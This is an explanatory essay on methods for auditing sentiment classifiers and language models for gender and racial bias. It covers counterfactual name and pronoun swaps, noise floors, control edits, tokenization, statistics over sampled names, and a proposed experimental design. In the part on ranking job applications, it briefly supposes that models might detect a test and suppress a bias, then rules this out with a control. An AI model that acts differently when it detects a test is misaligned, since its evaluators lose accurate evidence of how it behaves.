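A classifier's score should change if an edit changes the reviewer's opinion, and otherwise stay the same. Some edits that fail this test are easy to spot, such as changing "cute" to "manly", or the "driver" of a tour car to its "secretary", but others are harder to spot.

Some edits remove what readers know about a real person, such as replacing Meryl Streep's name with an unknown one in a comparison. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives an example from question answering. Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born in different years, so a program that ignored first names would get at least one of their birth years wrong.

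An edit can also change the kind of film a review describes. "She hides her pregnancy from her colleagues" could describe a serious drama, but with "he" and "his" it describes a farce. If the reviewer adds that nothing in the film is funny, the remark is a neutral description of the drama but a complaint about the farce. A lower score for the male version would then be correct.

Words that help to predict the star rating without expressing an opinion are a harder case. In the IMDB sample described earlier, 52% of the reviews about women were positive, compared with 55% of those about men. If the rest of a review gives no clue to its rating, a program that tries only to predict the rating should score it 0.52 if it is about a woman and 0.55 if it is about a man. For a review with a score of 0.95, the same evidence would move the score by about 0.006. Shifts of this size are common in the published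 experiments, so a classifier could acquire one simply by learning to predict its training labels well. But the shift would still be a mistake about what the reviewer wrote, because the opinion is the same in both versions.

Experimenters can check whether an edit preserved the opinion by showing each version to readers who haven't seen the other one and asking how favourable the review is. If the readers' ratings differ, the pair can't serve as evidence of bias.

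### Variation between repeated runs

Some of a prompted model's labels change between runs on the same text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that makes clinical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing anything. The decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% to 17.9% depending on the type of decision. Across six models, average rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

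It seems natural to compare the flip rate with this noise floor and to conclude that there is no bias if the two are about equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Let p be the chance that the male version of a review gets a positive label and q the chance that the female version does. The noise floors of the two versions are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), and

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

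Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8. The noise floors are 18% and 32%, averaging 25%, and the expected flip rate between genders is 26%. Changing the gender cuts the chance of a positive label by ten percentage points, but the flip rate is only one point above the average floor. If the experimenter had measured the floor on the female versions alone, the flip rate between genders (26%) would be lower than the rate between repeated runs (32%).

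The direction of the flips is much more informative. Among 1,000 such pairs, about 180 would be positive only in the male version and 80 only in the female version. If gender had no effect, these two numbers should be about equal.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a November 2026 audit, Young and Matthews applied a noise floor to medical decisions. They first gave four language models six cases of acute pain. They made the patient a man or a woman from one of four racial groups, and either stated this in the case or suggested it only through the patient's name. The models rated the pain and chose a type of painkiller. Young and Matthews ran each prompt several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices.

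The next table shows how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed when names signalled identity. The last two columns compare a white man with each of the other patients.

| Model | Same prompt, different seeds | Different identity, different seeds | Different identity, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
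| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 9.2% | 2.9% |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of percentages, because both include the randomness of a new seed. Two models changed their decisions somewhat more often when the identity changed than when it stayed the same, and two changed them slightly less often. The models look steadier than the noise floor in the last column only because using the same seed removes much of the randomness.

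Young and Matthews then extended the audit to 17 models and 50 cases written by a clinician. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. When they tested the direction of the differences, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after a correction for the number of tests in the whole study. Six were significant under a more lenient correction within a single model's results, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often. The pain ratings were precise enough to rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale in the clinician's cases. The opioid decisions were less precise, so moderate differences remain possible.

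The same method would work for a prompted model that labels film reviews. An experimenter would run every version of a review several times, then compare labels between runs of the same text and between versions that mention different identities, using different seeds in both comparisons. Extra runs would give a better estimate of how the model labels one review, but they couldn't replace testing more reviews.

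In a pilot for the pain audit, two of the four models always repeated the patient's own pain rating when the case included it, so the patient's identity could not affect their answers. Movie reviews pose the same problem because some IMDB reviews end with a line like "My score: 10". A model that relies on this line would look unbiased even if it reacted to names elsewhere.

### Control swaps

A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same score for the same text, so the variation between runs is zero and even the smallest shift exceeds it. A better comparison is the shift from a control swap, an edit of similar size that is unrelated to the protected attribute.

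In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference between the two is small enough to be chance. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

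The size of the control edit matters because paraphrasing more of a text can change more of a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the words in a set of medical cases, 6% of a smaller model's answers to one question changed. When they paraphrased 60%, 14% changed. A pronoun swap that alters 3% of a review therefore needs a control that also alters about 3%.

Repeated runs cannot replace control swaps in a prompted model either. In the same medical cases, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced larger changes than rerunning the prompt did, but only two of those 14 also produced larger changes than a paraphrase did.

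The method can still detect real effects. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of 4,472 short biographies were professors or nurses. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the control's. An experimenter who looked only at labels might have dismissed a consistent gender effect as negligible. Comparing flip rates, such as 14.9% and 14.1%, can likewise miss a small shift in one direction. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too disruptive and real effects harder to detect.

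For names, the natural control is another name from the same group. BiasFinder already produces these comparisons, since a review's 60 versions also form 870 same-gender pairs. In the earlier example of a classifier that labels 21 of 30 versions positive for each gender, 42% of the opposite-gender pairs flip, but so do 43% of the same-gender pairs. The published flips could therefore be checked for a gender effect without rerunning the classifiers, if the labels were saved.

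A control can also explain an apparently fair result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models always returned a tie, which could mean that they detected the test and suppressed a racial bias. But they also returned a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They tied any applications that were otherwise identical, so the ties are not evidence about race.

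### What else a name signals

Names are convenient for experiments because they fit into almost any review, but a name never signals only one attribute. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on naming and finds that a name's associations depend on time and place. Andrea tends to be a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class. In the United States, Black and white parents choose many of the same names. Tools that infer gender or race from names had error rates ranging from 4.6% to 86% when researchers compared their results with what people said about themselves.

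Such errors matter most in studies that sort unaltered reviews by the names in them. If two groups of reviews are the same size and 10% of each belongs in the other, a real difference of 5 percentage points shrinks by 20%, to 4. *Who Gets Counted?* found that when tools assigned each voter in North Carolina a single race, mainly from the name, they understated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters by 36% to 65%.

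The name inserted in a swap test doesn't belong to a real person, so it only needs to carry the intended association, but it may carry others too. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues collected 151,899 judgements of names from 11,530 people in the United States. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Even when they were told a person's level of education, they placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities.

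Choosing names that signal race more clearly can make this problem worse. Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to perceive DaShawn and Tanisha as Black names than Jalen and Nia. Less educated Black mothers more often choose names like DaShawn and Tanisha, while highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia. An experimenter who keeps only the names most readily recognised as Black will therefore tend to select for class as well.

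Butler and Homola defend name experiments against this objection in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*. They used a field experiment with many aliases, together with public records, to test whether people were responding to race or to something else. But their subjects were people, who may ignore a signal of class that affects a language model's output, or respond to one that doesn't.

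### Rare names and names in several pieces

Language models can also react to how a name is split into tokens, an effect with no close parallel in human readers. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a program divides a text into them before the model processes it. Common names are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. In the United States, white and male names are the most likely to be single tokens, so a difference between groups could come from how their names are split.

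An and Rudinger tried to separate the two explanations. They chose 686 first names and divided them by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, with up to 30 names in each subgroup. They inserted the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and had a fine-tuned BERT model answer the questions. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. When the person was called Nichelle, for instance, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

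This gave every name a profile of several hundred such rates. To compare two subgroups, the researchers averaged a few profiles from each and checked whether each remaining profile was closer to its own subgroup's average. If the model treated the subgroups alike, this method would sort about half the names correctly. It sorted almost all of them correctly in nearly every comparison, including those between Black and white women's names that were all single tokens. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. Both demographic association and token count therefore affected the model.

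The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently from BERT. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in the other models, so a list of names that is balanced for one classifier may be unbalanced for another. The method shows only that the model reacted differently to two subgroups, not that it favoured either. Names with several tokens tend to be rare, so rarity could explain part of the token effect.

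In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse directly compared the influence of several attributes. They asked models which of two first names fitted better in a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The names came from the 500 most popular in the United States in the 1980s and the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers each. The next table shows the size of each effect, ignoring its direction, averaged over the five models.

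| Difference between the two names | Average effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Position in the question | 1.83 |
| Gender | 0.51 |
| Age (1980s or 2010s name) | 0.34 |
| Popularity | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.12 |

The order of the names had a far larger effect than any of their attributes. Among the attributes, gender had the largest effect in four of the five models, but in Phi-3.5, age and popularity had larger effects. The ranking also depends on the units used for popularity, which is a matter of degree. The models generally favored names that were female, older, more popular and more often white.

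Token count made little difference to which name the models chose. This doesn't necessarily contradict An and Rudinger, because a list of very popular names contains few that a model splits into many tokens. The two studies also tested different things, and neither tested sentiment. The closest evidence for film reviews comes from Barriere and Cifuentes, whose classifier tended to score tweets slightly more positively when a name was less surprising. A fair comparison of groups therefore needs names of similar age and frequency, preferably with the same number of tokens in the classifier being tested.

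### Names are a sample too

Even balanced sets of names contain only some of the names in each group, and individual names can have their own effects. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men, whose only two names were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Most of this apparent disadvantage for white men came from the name Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Walsh's.

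An invented example shows how much this matters for statistics. An experimenter inserts ten male and ten female names into every review and averages the scores for each name. Within each gender, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.03. The mean for the male names is 0.01 higher than the mean for the female names. If we regard the names as samples from all male and all female names, the standard error of this difference is

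√(0.03² / 10 + 0.03² / 10) ≈ 0.013

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so a different choice of names could easily have reversed it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.04. Adding reviews would make the average for each of the 20 names more precise, but the standard error cannot fall below 0.013 without more names.

Suppose the experimenter treats only the reviews as a sample. For each review, they subtract the average score of the ten female versions from that of the ten male versions. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 across reviews, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.05 divided by the square root of the number of reviews.

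| Reviews | Standard error, reviews only | 0.01 in standard errors | Standard error, reviews and names | 0.01 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 2.0 | 0.0143 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 6.3 | 0.0135 | 0.7 |
| 25,000 | 0.0003 | 32 | 0.0134 | 0.7 |

With all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, the difference is 32 standard errors from zero. This shows that these ten male names score higher than these ten female names, but not that gender is the reason, because any two lists of ten names could differ, including two lists of male names.

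In their well-known study, Kiritchenko and Mohammad treated the sentences, rather than the names, as the sample in their significance tests for race. Most of the sentiment systems scored the European American names higher, but all of them processed the same forty names, so a few unusual names could have influenced many of the systems. Pronoun swaps avoid this problem because "he" and "she" are not a sample from a longer list.

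A simple check is to shuffle the names between the two groups and count how many of the possible groupings produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With ten names per group there are 184,756 groupings. With two per group there are only six, too few for any result of this check to be convincing. Another check is to leave out each name in turn, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) does with five names for each combination of race and gender. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of language models in several kinds of decision, found systematic disparities that did not depend on a few outliers, so an audit can avoid results that rest on a few names.

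Vohra and Ravikiran included the variation between names in their statistical model. They used 40 names to test five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They also planted disparities in the triage rankings to check that the analysis could find them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

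The only real solution is to use more names. With the spread in the example, 150 names per group would reduce the standard error to about 0.0035 and give the experiment roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. Combining first names with surnames doesn't supply this many independent names. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings of race, income, education and citizenship for 600 full names, which help experimenters balance their lists. But the 100 full names in a typical group come from just ten first names and ten surnames.

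### Other signals of the same identity

If a classifier reacts to race, it should react in a similar way however the text signals race. A January 2026 study tested this assumption on a very large scale. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, with four kinds of cue:

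- **Name:** a note that the user was called, for example, Tyrone.
- **Explicit label:** a note that the user was, for example, a Black male.
- **Earlier conversation:** a real exchange between a chatbot and a person from the group.
- **Dialect:** a translation of the question into African American English, used only for race.

Researchers measured how far each cue moved the answers from those given without a cue, then compared the pattern of changes across prompts. Names from different lists produced nearly identical patterns (a correlation of 0.99). The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels and only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The same kind of cue for Black and white users gave more similar results (0.98) than different kinds of cue for users of the same race (0.66). Part of the agreement probably comes from the format, since every name appeared in the same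 sort of note and the note itself can change an answer.

The conclusions about bias also depended on which cue signaled the user's race or gender. In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users and another showed a clear advantage for white users. The results for gender were just as inconsistent. A study with a single cue would have disagreed with the direction shown by most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names seldom disagreed with the majority, while dialect and earlier conversations often did.

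Cues to the same attribute can affect a model's answers differently, partly because models recognise some cues more easily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a name, depending on the list of names. Cues also change the writing. An earlier conversation makes a prompt longer and more complex, and dialect changes its grammar. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other models' answers, apparently because it was reacting to the language and not to an inferred race.

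Showing that a classifier associates a name with a group doesn't prove that the name affects its scores. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames. When guessing a person's schooling, all eight associated elite surnames with high status more than they did rare surnames that were equally unfamiliar. But when the models scored otherwise identical applicants, elite surnames brought no consistent advantage, and in five models any difference from common surnames was demonstrably tiny.

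Explicit group labels can also make a shift hard to attribute. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on film-review sentences from the SST collection and tested them on sentences that named a racial group. Most of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the group was "White" than the average for all groups. The researchers doubt that this is real bias against white people. American writers usually mention a person's race only if the person isn't white, so the models may be reacting to unusual phrases such as "White president". Some of the sentences can also sound political, such as those praising "White heritage". But the pattern also appeared in other test sets, including one made of neutral job descriptions.

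Film reviews contain a different mix of cues, mainly pronouns, names and nouns such as "actress". Nobody has measured how well these cues agree in IMDB reviews. Jentzsch and Turan came close by using three word lists, but each longer list added words to the previous one, so they didn't test each cue separately.

### An attribute is not a word

Some researchers object to measuring the effect of an attribute by swapping words. Kusner and colleagues define fairness by what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Gender affects which roles an actor gets, which scripts a studio buys and what a reviewer chooses to mention. If the lead in a war film had been a woman, the reviewer might have written more about her appearance and less about her authority. Replacing "he" with "she" leaves every other word of a review that was written about a man. Bellibatlu and colleagues point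 out that such a swap tests whether a model's output depends on the words, not what would have happened if the person had been different.

A related objection is that a change of gender can be worded in many ways. An experimenter can change the pronouns, the name, the nouns or all three, and each edit also changes the text's rhythm, word frequencies and tokens. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues argue that "the effect of gender" therefore has no single value. The argument comes from medical statistics, where a treatment's effect is poorly defined if the treatment has several versions with different results. The remedies are to specify one version exactly, to show that the result is the same for many versions, or to estimate an average over a stated set of versions.

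A classifier's sensitivity to a word can matter even if the classifier has no concept of the attribute the word signals. If it lowers the score whenever a review contains "she", reviews about women score lower whether or not it has any concept of gender, which is a problem for a company that ranks films by these scores. When a name signals several attributes at once, their combined effect can be the one worth measuring, since Crabtree and colleagues note that race and class may also combine to produce discrimination outside the laboratory. And if a model handles rare names badly, groups with rarer names are worse off even if the model has learned nothing about those groups.

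This reply supports a narrower claim than many papers make. It can be true and important that a classifier scores reviews with these Turkish names lower, even if the classifier is not prejudiced against Turks. The cause matters most to anyone who wants to fix the problem. If the classifier reacts to rarity, balancing the training reviews by nationality might not help, but adding more rare names of every nationality might. The reply also doesn't justify edits that change a review's opinion, because a classifier should be sensitive to those.

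### A better test

An experiment on gender in IMDB reviews could deal with most of these problems at moderate cost:

1. **Choose the reviews.** Take about 1,000 reviews that discuss one main person, including lukewarm ones. Leave out those in which gender matters to the plot or the reviewer states a score. Replace famous names in every version, including the one that keeps the original gender.
2. **Choose the names.** Use about 150 male and 150 female names with similar age, popularity and perceived class, and the same distribution of token counts in the classifier being tested. Each review needs only ten random names of each gender, so the names require 20,000 classifications.
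3. **Vary the signal.** Change only the name in one set of versions, using sentences without pronouns. Change only pronouns and gendered nouns in another set, where the text refers to "the lead" instead of a name. Change everything together in a third.
4. **Add controls.** Compare names of the same gender with each other, and make neutral edits that change as many words as the pronoun swap does. Run a prompted model several times on each version. Also reverse the opinion in some reviews, to confirm that the classifier notices when it should.
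5. **Check the texts.** Ask readers to rate a random sample of single versions, without seeing the other versions or the classifier's scores. Discard any type of edit that changes their judgement of the opinion.
6. **Analyse the direction.** Use the signed difference in score, or in log-odds if available, and treat both the reviews and the names as samples. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.01, before seeing any results. Then plant a difference of that size in a copy of the data to see whether the analysis finds it.

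For ethnic groups, an experimenter may run out of suitable names. With 50 names per group and the same spread between names, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.017.

If female names, pronouns and nouns all lower the score by more than the control edits do, gender is the most likely explanation. If only the names lower it, the experimenter should look for something else the names have in common. If replacing one male name with another changes the score just as much, the classifier is unstable, and the shift for female names is not evidence of gender bias.
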